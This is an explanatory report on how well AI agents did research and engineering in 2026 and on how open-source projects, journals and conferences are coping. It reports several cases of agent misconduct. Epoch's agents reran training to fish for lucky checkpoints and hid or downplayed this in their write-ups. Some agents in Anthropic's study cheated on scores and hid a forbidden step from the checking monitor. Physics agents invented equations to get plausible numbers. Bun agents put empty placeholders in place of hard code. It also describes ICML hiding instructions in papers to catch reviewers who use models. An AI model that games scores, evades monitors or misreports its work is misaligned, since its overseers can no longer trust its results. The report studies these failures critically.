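Agents can now do most of the engineering in a research project by themselves, but an expert still needs to check their conclusions. In experiments published in 2026, agents did best when a computer could score every attempt. They did worse when they had to decide for themselves what counted as good evidence, and in some write-ups they made weak results look strong. The researchers mostly left the agents alone and judged the work at the end, whereas Schwartz caught his model's errors because he supervised it closely and knew the subject.

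### Two papers that the experts rejected

One way to test automated research is to send AI-written papers to a conference. Clune (2026) reports in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* that a paper by The AI Scientist, a fully automated system, passed the first round of review at a machine-learning workshop that accepts 70 percent of submissions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) add in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that reviewers considered three of the system's papers and only one scored high enough. They also distrust this test because review decisions are inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, and about half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other.

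Kirgis and colleagues chose better-informed judges. They took the central question from each of two not-yet-published papers by human teams, gave it to an agent, and asked members of each team to grade the agent's paper as a conference submission. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about a kind of model that makes predictions from tables, and how to detect when new data differ from the data it started with.

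Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 to spend on the model, rented graphics processors (GPUs) for experiments, and full web access. The researchers fixed a software bug and asked for a more readable rewrite, but did not direct the research.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. But the original authors gave the persona paper 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the paper on tables 1 out of 6, a strong rejection.

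The main reason was weak evidence. The agents tested their ideas on small sets of artificial or hand-picked examples, then treated each failure as a finding. In the project on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and argued that no such signal existed. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

The agents also committed too early. The one studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours and then never tried another, although it had more than 100 hours left. Both spent less than half of their model budget. A person with that much time and money left would probably have designed a better experiment.

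Criticism from AI reviewers did not help much. The agents could send drafts to several reviewers, including a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. In 15 rounds that copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

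Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or faked results in the final papers. Helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent had instructions to double-check their work and caught every case. The agents also dropped attractive claims that the evidence went against.

Two papers are a very small sample. The judges also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the question in their own way. The agents had to hand in something, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. They repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and saw most of the same failings, except that this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days. So the choice of model and agent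 program probably doesn't explain the rejections.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a narrower test, in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a new method of post-training, the stage that refines a language model after it has learned from its main body of text. The score to beat came from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by people in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access.

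Neither came close. On a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement over the starting point. However, the method slowed training and included changes the task didn't allow. When Epoch counted only the allowed changes and compared scores after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

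The agents' own write-ups were more flattering. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones, and their records show they recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out. Both also described their methods at length without making clear that the methods had little effect or that much of the idea was old.

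Every training run involves some luck, so rerunning a useless method and reporting only the best run can make it look effective. Suppose the method leaves the average score unchanged, and scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will then beat the average by about 1.5 points, and the best of 100 by about 2.5.

Opus 4.8 had not done this in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. The models were different, but so were the agents' incentives. Epoch's agents could raise their score with reruns, while the agents writing conference papers had to persuade a reviewer.

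Epoch also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. These models could remember a method and make it work instead of inventing one, so a better score is not evidence of greater inventiveness. Astra scored highest with a method it developed from a partial copy of SDPO. It did not name SDPO in its account, but it had searched the supplied code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments.

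Neither of the newer models matched the original paper, and Fable 5 fell short even when Epoch gave it the paper's text. The second result is more informative because it suggests that coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle, and that making it work was also difficult.

The test covers only one invention, SDPO, which Epoch chose after it had already succeeded. Many human researchers who set out to invent a training method also fail, and Epoch did not report how a typical one would do with 3,000 GPU-hours. Kirgis and colleagues also write that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If those limits applied in Epoch's test, the model's failure is a poor guide to what it could do without them.

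Newer models also fall short on Epoch's everyday work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Repeating what others have published

Reproducing a published result requires no new ideas, so it tests execution more directly. *PRBench* (2026) is a set of 30 such tasks from 11 subfields of physics, with material from more than 20 research groups at Peking University. The results come from calculations and simulations, not experiments. An agent has to work out the method from the paper, write the code and arrive at the same numbers.

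No agent fully reproduced the results of any paper. The best, Codex running GPT-5.3, scored 34 percent overall. The commentary *AI Is Bad at Physics* explains that the score also includes credit for understanding the paper and for code quality. All the agents did well on questions about the methods.

Some of the mistakes were small slips, such as a wrong sign in a formula. Others changed the problem. One task called for a detailed model of the atomic nucleus, in which the forces on each particle depend on all the others. The agent instead solved a much simpler equation for a single particle in a fixed field. In another task, the original paper used the letter k for the tension in the "string" that binds quarks together. The agent confused it with κ, a different quantity that modern software uses.

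In such cases the code often ran without an error message, which the agents tended to take as a sign of success. When they did notice a bad result, they sometimes simplified the problem further or made up equations that gave plausible numbers. Claude had done much the same when it adjusted Schwartz's plots. A physicist would usually try a special case with a known answer first.

GPT-5.3 is several versions old, and by autumn 2026 newer models solved far more of the day-long physics problems. But *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), published in October, still found a large gap between understanding a paper and reliably reproducing its evidence. Its 93 reproduction tasks come from 12 research areas in fields such as chemistry, biology and robotics.

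Kirgis and colleagues note that agents have become far better at reproducing published research in the past two years. In some tests, the agent receives the original code and data and has to make the existing software run. PRBench requires the agent to fill in details the physicists left out, which takes knowledge of the field as well as programming skill.

### When a computer keeps score

Agents did much better in a study at Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Public benchmarks already measured all ten.

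For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one GPU and received a score. It could then see what the other agents had tried and propose something better. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code first and blocked methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.

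The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each benchmark:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a model resists 60 percent of jailbreaks before training and 80 percent afterwards, the method has closed half the gap to 100 percent. For each behaviour, Chen and colleagues combined the shares of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together before taking a root. A method that did nothing on one benchmark therefore scored zero overall, however well it did on the rest. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

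For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflated it somewhat. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero, which is unsurprising for untested first attempts. The study shows that a fast search with feedback beats a single untested proposal, but not that the agents have better ideas than people who can also experiment.

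The improvements are better supported than the comparison with people. For every behaviour, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced the bad behaviour in most of the open-ended conversations that Chen and colleagues used as a final test. The variety of benchmarks seems to matter, since agents that worked towards only one did not find a method that generalised.

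Kirgis and colleagues had used the same model, Opus 4.8, so the difference in results must come mostly from the task and the set-up.

| | Open research questions | Measured bad behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | Six days | Up to 48 hours |
| Feedback during the work | Written criticism from AI reviewers | A score for each trained model |
| What the agent had to decide | Which evidence would answer the question | Which method to try next |
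| Final judge | Authors of the original papers | Benchmarks and automated conversations |
| Outcome | Two rejections | Improvement on all ten behaviours |

An agent can see from a score that an approach has failed, and by how much, whereas with written criticism it has to work out which of a dozen complaints is fatal. Mathematics offers a similar advantage when a computer can check each step of a proof. But a score does not make every problem easy, since Epoch's agents had one too and mostly failed. Epoch counted a method as a success only if it was good enough to match a recent published advance, while Chen and colleagues counted any improvement that survived their tests.

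Agents also sometimes cheat to raise their scores. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 agent runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, as Epoch's agents had done. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the model that checked their code.

Much research on AI safety has no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that work on the important tasks is often hard to judge, and that agents could make systematic errors in it that neither people nor other agents notice. The developers would then be confident in a method that doesn't work. The paper argues for this risk but doesn't measure it, and the risk is another case of the shared blind spot. Chen and colleagues partly agree, since they chose measurable failures so that people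 would not have to judge whether a fix worked.

### Can models judge research?

If models could recognise good research, they might supply the missing score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers rated them from 1 to 5, discussed disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings.

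Before discussion, the experts agreed on which proposal was better only 53 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 percent for judgements that they made after discussion and felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points, with an estimated agreement of 77 percent, so the models were tested on unusually clear cases.

Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the experts 60 percent of the time. Almost every model scored close enough to 50 percent that it could have been guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest at other work.

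A sample of 92 pairs is too small to rank the models or to establish that Fable 5 can judge proposals better than chance. A model guessing at random would get 46 right on average, and between 37 and 55 about 95 percent of the time. Fable 5 got about 55. If ten models were guessing, the best of them would do at least that well about a third of the time. The results are better evidence that Fable 5 trails the experts, because its score is 17 percentage points below theirs and has a margin of error of about ten.

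Part of that gap may exist because models give too much weight to how directly a proposal answers its question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models do this when two proposals answer the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are among the 92, it was right on only about four of the other 18, which is worse than chance. A consistent preference that experts don't share can produce such a result.

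One reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither side had a fair chance. By the reader's estimate, the experts spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web. More effort might raise both figures. The expert labels are also opinions about which experiment would be worth doing, since nobody ran the experiments.

The wording of the prompt also affects the judgement. *SoundnessBench* (2026) uses proposals drawn from submissions to ICLR, another machine-learning conference. With a standard prompt, the older model Llama 3.3 70B approved nearly everything, so it recognised every proposal that experts considered sound but only 5 percent of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it recognised 56 percent of the unsound proposals but only 74 percent of the sound ones. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment,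 by contrast, rejected draft after draft. Since both papers were bad, it is unclear whether those reviewers recognised the faults or would have rejected good papers too.

### Choosing a question and pursuing it

Some of the newest evidence suggests that models carry out research well but choose questions badly. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Hall and Myers also mention broader analyses that are more favourable to the models. According to these, AI has been getting twice as good at directing its own research every three months since December 2025, and it now does better than human experts.

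*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a different weakness in agents, which were better at finding the directions that researchers went on to study than at turning them into concrete approaches. It gave agents the literature of a research area up to the end of 2025, had them write proposals, and compared over 90,000 of these with the area's 2026 papers. This comparison could penalise a good idea simply because it matches no paper. But in a separate review, experts who did not know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest marks to ideas that no human paper shared. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success.

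The studies involve different tasks. A plan for a single study is shorter than a research programme, and a model can finish it before any experiment goes wrong. Kirgis and colleagues' agents also started well, and their first hypotheses resembled the original authors' early approaches. Their judgement failed later, when experiments gave disappointing results and the agents had to decide whether to abandon the idea, test it properly or look for another.

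## How are open-source projects, journals and universities coping?

Open-source projects and scientific publishers are coping mostly by restricting what they accept, and there is little evidence yet that the restrictions work well. AI has made it easy to submit a bug report, a code change or a paper, so n in the earlier formula for escaped defects goes up, but reviewers are often volunteers with no more time than before. A bad submission takes its sender a few minutes but may take the reviewer a day. Even good submissions can overwhelm reviewers, as the maintainers of one widely used program and many mathematicians discovered in 2026.

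### Curl's bad reports, and then its good ones

The data-transfer program curl has perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. In April 2019 the project set up a bug bounty, paying people who report security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the bounty uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid more than $100,000.

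In earlier years, more than 15 percent of the reports sent to the curl project's bug bounty described a real vulnerability. In 2025 the share fell below 5 percent as people sent in flaws that language models had made up. The security team had to investigate each claim before rejecting it, and Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, says this took a serious mental toll. He ended the bounty on 31 January 2026.

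The payments help explain why people sent such poor reports. Curl paid about $1,150 for each confirmed vulnerability, so a report with a 5 percent chance of success was worth about $57 to its sender. That is good pay for ten minutes with a chatbot, though not for two days of investigation. But money can't be the whole explanation, because the open-source projects Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties and saw no meaningful rise in reports. Stenberg did not know why curl fared worse.

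Reports fell sharply after the bounty ended. But curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a platform for security reports, to GitHub, so either change could have caused the drop. Curl returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards, and the reports were much better. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the junk reports were gone. According to daily.dev's summary of his post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos*, the share of reports confirmed was back to about 15 or 16 percent, and nearly every report showed signs of AI help. When a reader asked how curl had achieved this, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

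The better reports brought more work. In *The pressure*, a post from later in the spring, Stenberg writes that curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025. If 15 percent of them describe real vulnerabilities, the team has four or five to fix each month, up from fewer than one a month in 2025. It also receives about 25 reports a month that don't describe one, up from about 15, because the total has grown faster than the share of bad reports has fallen.

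A real vulnerability also takes longer to deal with than an invented one, because someone has to write a fix, work out when the flaw entered the code and publish an explanation. Stenberg was already working about 50 hours a week on curl, and for the first time his wife said she was worried about his hours. Users still benefit, because each confirmed report leads to a repair. The flaws have also been fairly minor, with none rated high-severity since October 2023.

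### Limits on who may contribute

Other projects have struggled with AI-written pull requests. Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, now accepts contributions by invitation only. In February 2026 GitHub acknowledged that poor AI-generated contributions were overwhelming maintainers. It called this an "Eternal September", after the period in the 1990s when newcomers joined online discussion groups faster than regular members could teach them the customs. GitHub now lets maintainers accept pull requests only from established collaborators, temporarily limit activity, and post banners explaining their rules.

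Such limits are bound to reduce the number of pull requests, but they screen contributors rather than the quality of their work. They exclude a stranger with a careful two-line fix along with everyone who pasted in a chatbot's first answer. Open-source projects have often found their next maintainers among such strangers, and newcomers can't earn an invitation with good work if maintainers won't look at it. This loss is hard to measure because nobody can count the contributions that people never send.

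### The rsync dispute

Limits on outsiders don't help users who object to a maintainer's own use of AI. Some users of rsync, a tool that many people use for backups, raised this objection in May 2026. After version 3.4.3 came out on 20 May, several users reported that they could no longer make incremental backups, which copy only what has changed since the last one. They looked through the project's history and found dozens of recent commits credited to "tridge and claude". Tridge is Andrew Tridgell, one of rsync's creators. A user posted a complaint on GitHub with an obscene title that accused the project of vibe coding, and it spread widely on social media.

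Tridgell replied in a blog post, "rsync and outrage", that he had used AI to add test suites and "defence-in-depth hardening techniques", which are extra layers of protection in case one fails. These are sensible uses of AI, and a shared credit with Claude doesn't show that nobody read the code.

Users had good reason to be upset about their broken backups and, given the timing, to suspect AI. But to show that AI caused the fault, someone would have to find the commit that broke the backups and check whether Claude wrote the faulty part. Even then, a person might have made the same mistake, because a stricter security check can easily block something that users rely on. Tridgell's reply doesn't settle the matter either. Hardening changes can break things, and his new tests did not prevent the faulty release.

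Some users planned to switch to openrsync, an alternative from the OpenBSD project. Tridgell pointed out that openrsync fails his AI-assisted tests, a comment that Thom Holwerda, editor of the news site OSNews, called "childish and unnecessary". The test result is weak evidence about openrsync's reliability, because a program can fail tests written for rsync by having fewer features.

Tridgell was blamed partly because he had credited Claude. Other maintainers may decide it is safer to leave the credit out, which would make AI-written code harder to trace.

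### Could vibe coding reduce the supply of open-source software?

Maintainers may also suffer if people use their software without ever contacting them. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, built an economic model of this problem. It concerns packages, the ready-made pieces of free software from which programmers assemble larger programs. The argument runs as follows:

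1. Agents get better at choosing and combining packages, so more people use packages through an agent.
2. This makes software cheaper to build, which encourages developers to start new projects.
3. People who use a package through an agent don't read its documentation, report bugs or come across the maintainer's paid services. The maintainer therefore gets less money and recognition per user.
4. Some developers stop sharing their work, and others never start.
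5. New software is built from existing packages, so a smaller supply makes development more expensive and discourages still more developers.

The outcome depends on whether the savings in step 2 outweigh the losses in step 3. Koren and colleagues calculate the share of users who go through an agent, v, as:

v = ζ^θ / (1 + ζ^θ)

Here ζ is how productive it is to use a package through an agent, relative to using it directly, and θ is how readily people switch between the two. If both are equally productive (ζ = 1), half of users choose the agent. If θ is 3, using an agent needs to be only about a third more productive for 70 percent of users to choose it.

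The maintainer's return per user, π, is:

π = π₀ × (1 − v)

where π₀ is the return when everyone uses the package directly. If 70 percent of users switch to agents, the return falls by 70 percent. The agents also reduce development costs, but only by about 12 percent with the paper's preferred values. That is enough to make up for an 11 percent fall in returns. The formulas then imply that developers share 70 percent fewer packages and that users are about 36 percent worse off, even though the agents are better.

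These results depend on the second formula's assumption that maintainers earn no money or reputation from people who use their work through agents. Koren and colleagues support this assumption with the example of Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for designing web pages. Its creator reported that visits to the documentation had fallen about 40 percent since early 2023 and that revenue had fallen close to 80 percent, although more people than ever were using the toolkit.

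Other projects depend less on direct contact with users. Curl earns money from support contracts, which a company may buy whether or not its programmers read the documentation, and Stenberg says he works on it mainly because he loves it. But Koren and colleagues calculate that if agent users contribute nothing, at least 84 percent of maintainers' returns would have to come from income and motivation that don't depend on direct contact for developers to keep starting as many projects as before. In a version of their model where only professional developers use AI and everyone else still deals with projects directly, developers start more projects and packages get better.

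The model also assumes that the cost of documenting and maintaining a package stays constant. The number of shared packages is proportional to the return per user divided by this cost, so if agents also cut the cost by 70 percent, the number would not fall. Stenberg's experience suggests that AI can also increase it.

Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies pay maintainers according to how often agents use their packages, much as Spotify pays musicians. Agents already identify the packages they load, so the companies could count each use. It would be harder to get competing companies to agree to pay for something they now use for free.

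### More papers, and reviews written by machines

Scientific conferences have a similar shortage of reviewers. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions to its main track in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020. Language models make papers faster to write, but some of the growth comes from the rapid expansion of the field itself.

Some of the extra work is careless. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, checked 4,841 papers that NeurIPS had accepted in 2025. In January 2026 it reported finding about 100 invented references in roughly 50 of them. That is only about 1 percent of the papers, and a fake reference doesn't make a paper's results wrong. But several reviewers had approved each of these papers, and whether a reference exists is one of the easiest things to check.

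Reviewers also use language models. ICLR's 2026 conference needed nearly 76,000 reviews, almost four per submission. Pangram, another company that sells AI detectors, classified 21 percent of them as written entirely by AI. This figure is an estimate, because detectors make mistakes and reviewers rarely admit to using a model. Some journals may also use AI reviews. A reader commenting on *Theoretical Physics Slop* wrote that a large publisher's journal had sent them an AI-generated referee report. If language models write both a paper and its reviews, they may miss the same errors, and no person would be checking for them.

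In October 2025 arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles (surveys of other people's research) and position papers (arguments for a view) unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. Its volunteer moderators were receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them little more than annotated lists of references. The rule saves the moderators time, but somebody at a journal or conference now has to read those papers first, and good review articles reach readers later.

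Most journals don't allow a language model to be an author, and neither does arXiv, which would not let Schwartz list Claude as a co-author. Journals expect an author to answer for the accuracy of the work, declare conflicts of interest, and correct or withdraw the paper if it is wrong, and a model can't do any of this. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many medical journals follow, asks authors to disclose at submission whether and how they used AI. ArXiv asks authors to report significant use of AI and holds them responsible for everything in the paper, however they produced it.

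These rules make clear whom to blame for a mistake, but the author list no longer shows who had the idea. After Hsu's paper on quantum mechanics, some people argued that he should have listed the model as a co-author. Readers would learn more from a detailed statement of what the model did, and the paper would still name a responsible person. Peter Woit, who wrote *Theoretical Physics Slop*, expects many researchers to use models to publish more papers without disclosing it.

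One of Woit's readers hoped that a flood of AI-generated theories would finally lead physics journals to reject the unproductive kinds of work that people had long been publishing without AI. Woit saw no reason to expect this, because the journals had not learned to tell good work from bad when they had fewer papers to judge.

### Who reads 722 mathematics papers?

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the papers came in 372 groups and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about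 as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If we assume, for illustration, that a specialist needs a modest two weeks to check each paper, checking all of them would take about 30 years of work.

The results included a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker form of a famous conjecture about prime numbers. In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that if a human had done this, "it would be an instant Fields Medal". Another mathematician, Roman Sauer, called two solutions to very different problems "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' first responses. He recognised one of his own techniques in both because they drew on a paper he had written with Sabine Braun and on another mathematician's extension of it. Other results need readers with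 equally specialised knowledge, and a field may have only a handful of them.

About 42 percent of the papers came with a computer-checked proof of their main result, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). Somebody still had to confirm that each theorem in the computer's language matched the original problem, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that nobody had done so by 10 October. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics. Those 17 are about 2 percent of the papers, but the share with errors could be higher, since few people could have read many papers in four days.

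Mathematicians also complained about unclear writing, the lack of systematic computer checks and missing credit for earlier work, as Developpez.com reported in *« De la pure folie »*. Poor writing is a bigger problem here than in an ordinary paper, because readers can't ask the author what a step means. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results.

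OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians before the release. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the advisers as calling the release "the beginning, not the completion". The company promised to write clearer papers with better citations in future, and to fund workshops and conferences where mathematicians could study the results.

It tried a different approach on 26 October, when it announced three more discoveries. In OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it described its AI-written manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the results. The experts recommended a different plan for each discovery:

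- In mathematics, OpenAI published a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle in every direction, and left researchers to organise the reading themselves.
- In computer science, it would assemble an outside group to study its disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how slowly computers must solve certain problems.
- In physics, it held back a result about the theory of the strong nuclear force, and left a group of outside experts to decide how to release it.

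Calling the manuscripts raw data is more honest than presenting them as finished papers, but it confirms that somebody else has to finish them. Many researchers remained annoyed, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026), a Chinese report on interviews by The Verge. They wanted the whole field to be able to join the checking and asked why OpenAI should choose the experts who control it. Holding a result back spares researchers another sudden flood of results, but it also gives the chosen experts a head start in building on it. It is too early to tell which of the three plans will produce the best understanding.

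Experts cited in The Straits Times expect students, especially graduate students, to feel the upheaval most. A mathematics thesis usually depends on an unsolved problem that a doctoral student can solve in a few years, and a release like OpenAI's can solve it overnight. *« De la pure folie »* reports that the October release wiped out years of work and some thesis projects. Universities could respond by changing what they ask of a thesis or whom they hire.

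### Disclosure, fees, screening and more reviewers

Asking people to disclose AI use has not been a good filter. Curl added a question about AI to its submission form before it ended the bounty. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, people answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting that they had used AI. Bans did not work well either, because a banned person could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. Honest disclosure still helps a reviewer decide where to look first. A journal can also punish a named researcher for lying more easily than curl can punish an anonymous account.

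Even perfect disclosure of AI use would not help curl's maintainers decide which reports to read. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that Stenberg already knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. Nearly every report now involves AI, so rejecting AI-assisted reports would discard almost all the real vulnerabilities.

Detecting AI is more useful where people have agreed not to use it. In 2026, ICML, another large machine-learning conference, tested some reviewers who had promised not to use language models, many of whom had also submitted papers. The organisers hid instructions in the papers under review that told any model reading them to put certain phrases in its review. In March they rejected nearly 500 papers, about 2 percent of submissions, because a reviewer linked to each paper had broken the promise. This method gave much stronger evidence than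 a detector that guesses from writing style, but it can't catch a reviewer who removes the hidden text, and it doesn't show whether the remaining reviews are any good.

A fee would discourage careless reports. If a report is worth $57 to its sender on average, a $60 fee would make sending it unprofitable. The project could refund the fee for reports made in good faith, so that serious researchers would lose little. Stenberg has considered charging, but he thinks international payments and disputed charges would create more work, and that some people with real vulnerabilities to report would not or could not pay. He preferred to stop paying rewards first, but has not ruled out a fee.

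Fees, bans and invitations are all meant to reduce the number of submissions. That makes sense when most submissions are bad, as they were at curl in 2025, but it makes less sense when many are good, because attackers can still find any real vulnerability that a project refuses to hear about. Projects that receive many good reports need more people to handle them. Stenberg has asked the companies that use curl to buy support contracts so that the project can pay more developers, but he said, "I totally expect us to ride out this storm by ourselves."

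## Which ways of checking work?

The most reliable checks compare new work with a standard that existed beforehand, such as an old test suite, a known result or the formal statement of a theorem. In 2026 such standards let people accept a million-line AI rewrite of a program and a 17-million-line AI-written proof without reading all of either. Most software and science lacks such a complete standard, so people have to combine weaker checks and choose which parts to read themselves.

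| Method | What a pass tells you | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that predate the new code | The program behaves as expected in the tested cases | Building the tests, often over years | Anything no test covers |
| Automatic scans and random input | No known bad pattern or crash turned up | Computing time | Code that runs smoothly but does the wrong thing |
| Review by a separate model | The model found no fault that it could recognise | Computing time, and people's time for false alarms | Shared blind spots |
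| Formal proof | The statement follows from the axioms | Writing an exact statement, and computing time | Whether the statement says what somebody meant |
| A person reading selected parts | Those parts make sense to someone who knows the project | Expert time | Faults in the unread parts |
| Reproducing a known result | The method works in at least one case | Usually small | Errors that appear only in new cases |
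| A second person | Two people agree | Up to twice the time | Mistakes that both make |
| Real use | Nobody has noticed a serious fault so far | Users suffer from the faults | Rare faults and security flaws |

### A million lines judged by old tests

Bun runs programs written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, and has over 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner began writing it in 2021 in the language Zig. Zig programmers have to release memory themselves when a program has finished with it, and Bun had many bugs in which it released memory too early, twice or never. The language Rust releases most memory automatically. Its compiler, which turns code into a runnable program, also rejects much of the code that would cause such bugs.

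In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how Claude agents rewrote Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May 2026, using about $165,000 worth of computing at public prices. Most of the work used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the project well would have needed about a year, with no time for other improvements, so he would never have done it by hand. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he had access that most programmers lack and his employer benefits from the story.

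Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the decisions down as a guide. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust version, two others reviewed it for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers could not see the writer's reasoning and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. Sumner tried this process on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the busiest times, about 64 copies were working at once.

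None of the first draft worked. The agents had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors before they could start on the test suite. On Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million assertions, each of which compares a result with the expected one.

The tests made the project possible because they are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript. They run on Bun like any other program and check its behavior, so they work whether Bun is written in Zig or Rust. If the tests had been in Zig, the agents would have had to translate them too, and could have made the same mistake in a test and in the code it was meant to check. The agents also used the suite to see what to do next. Two days after its first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23.

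On 14 May the suite passed on all six supported combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner merged the change, which added just over a million lines. He had confirmed that the agents had not skipped or deleted any tests, a sensible precaution because they had started replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders when he asked them earlier to get the code to compile.

Other teams have used existing tests in the same way. Willison describes a team at Reco that used AI to rewrite JSONata, a language for querying data, in the programming language Go. The first working version took seven hours and $400, and the team checked it with JSONata's own tests. The team then ran the old and new versions side by side for a week to confirm that they gave the same results. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, used an agent to make the company's template software 53 percent faster on a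 benchmark, with 974 tests to show whether a change had broken anything.

All three projects were unusually easy to check because the old program already defined the right answers. The $165,000 also leaves out the cost of Bun's test suite, which its developers had been building for years.

### Faults that the tests missed

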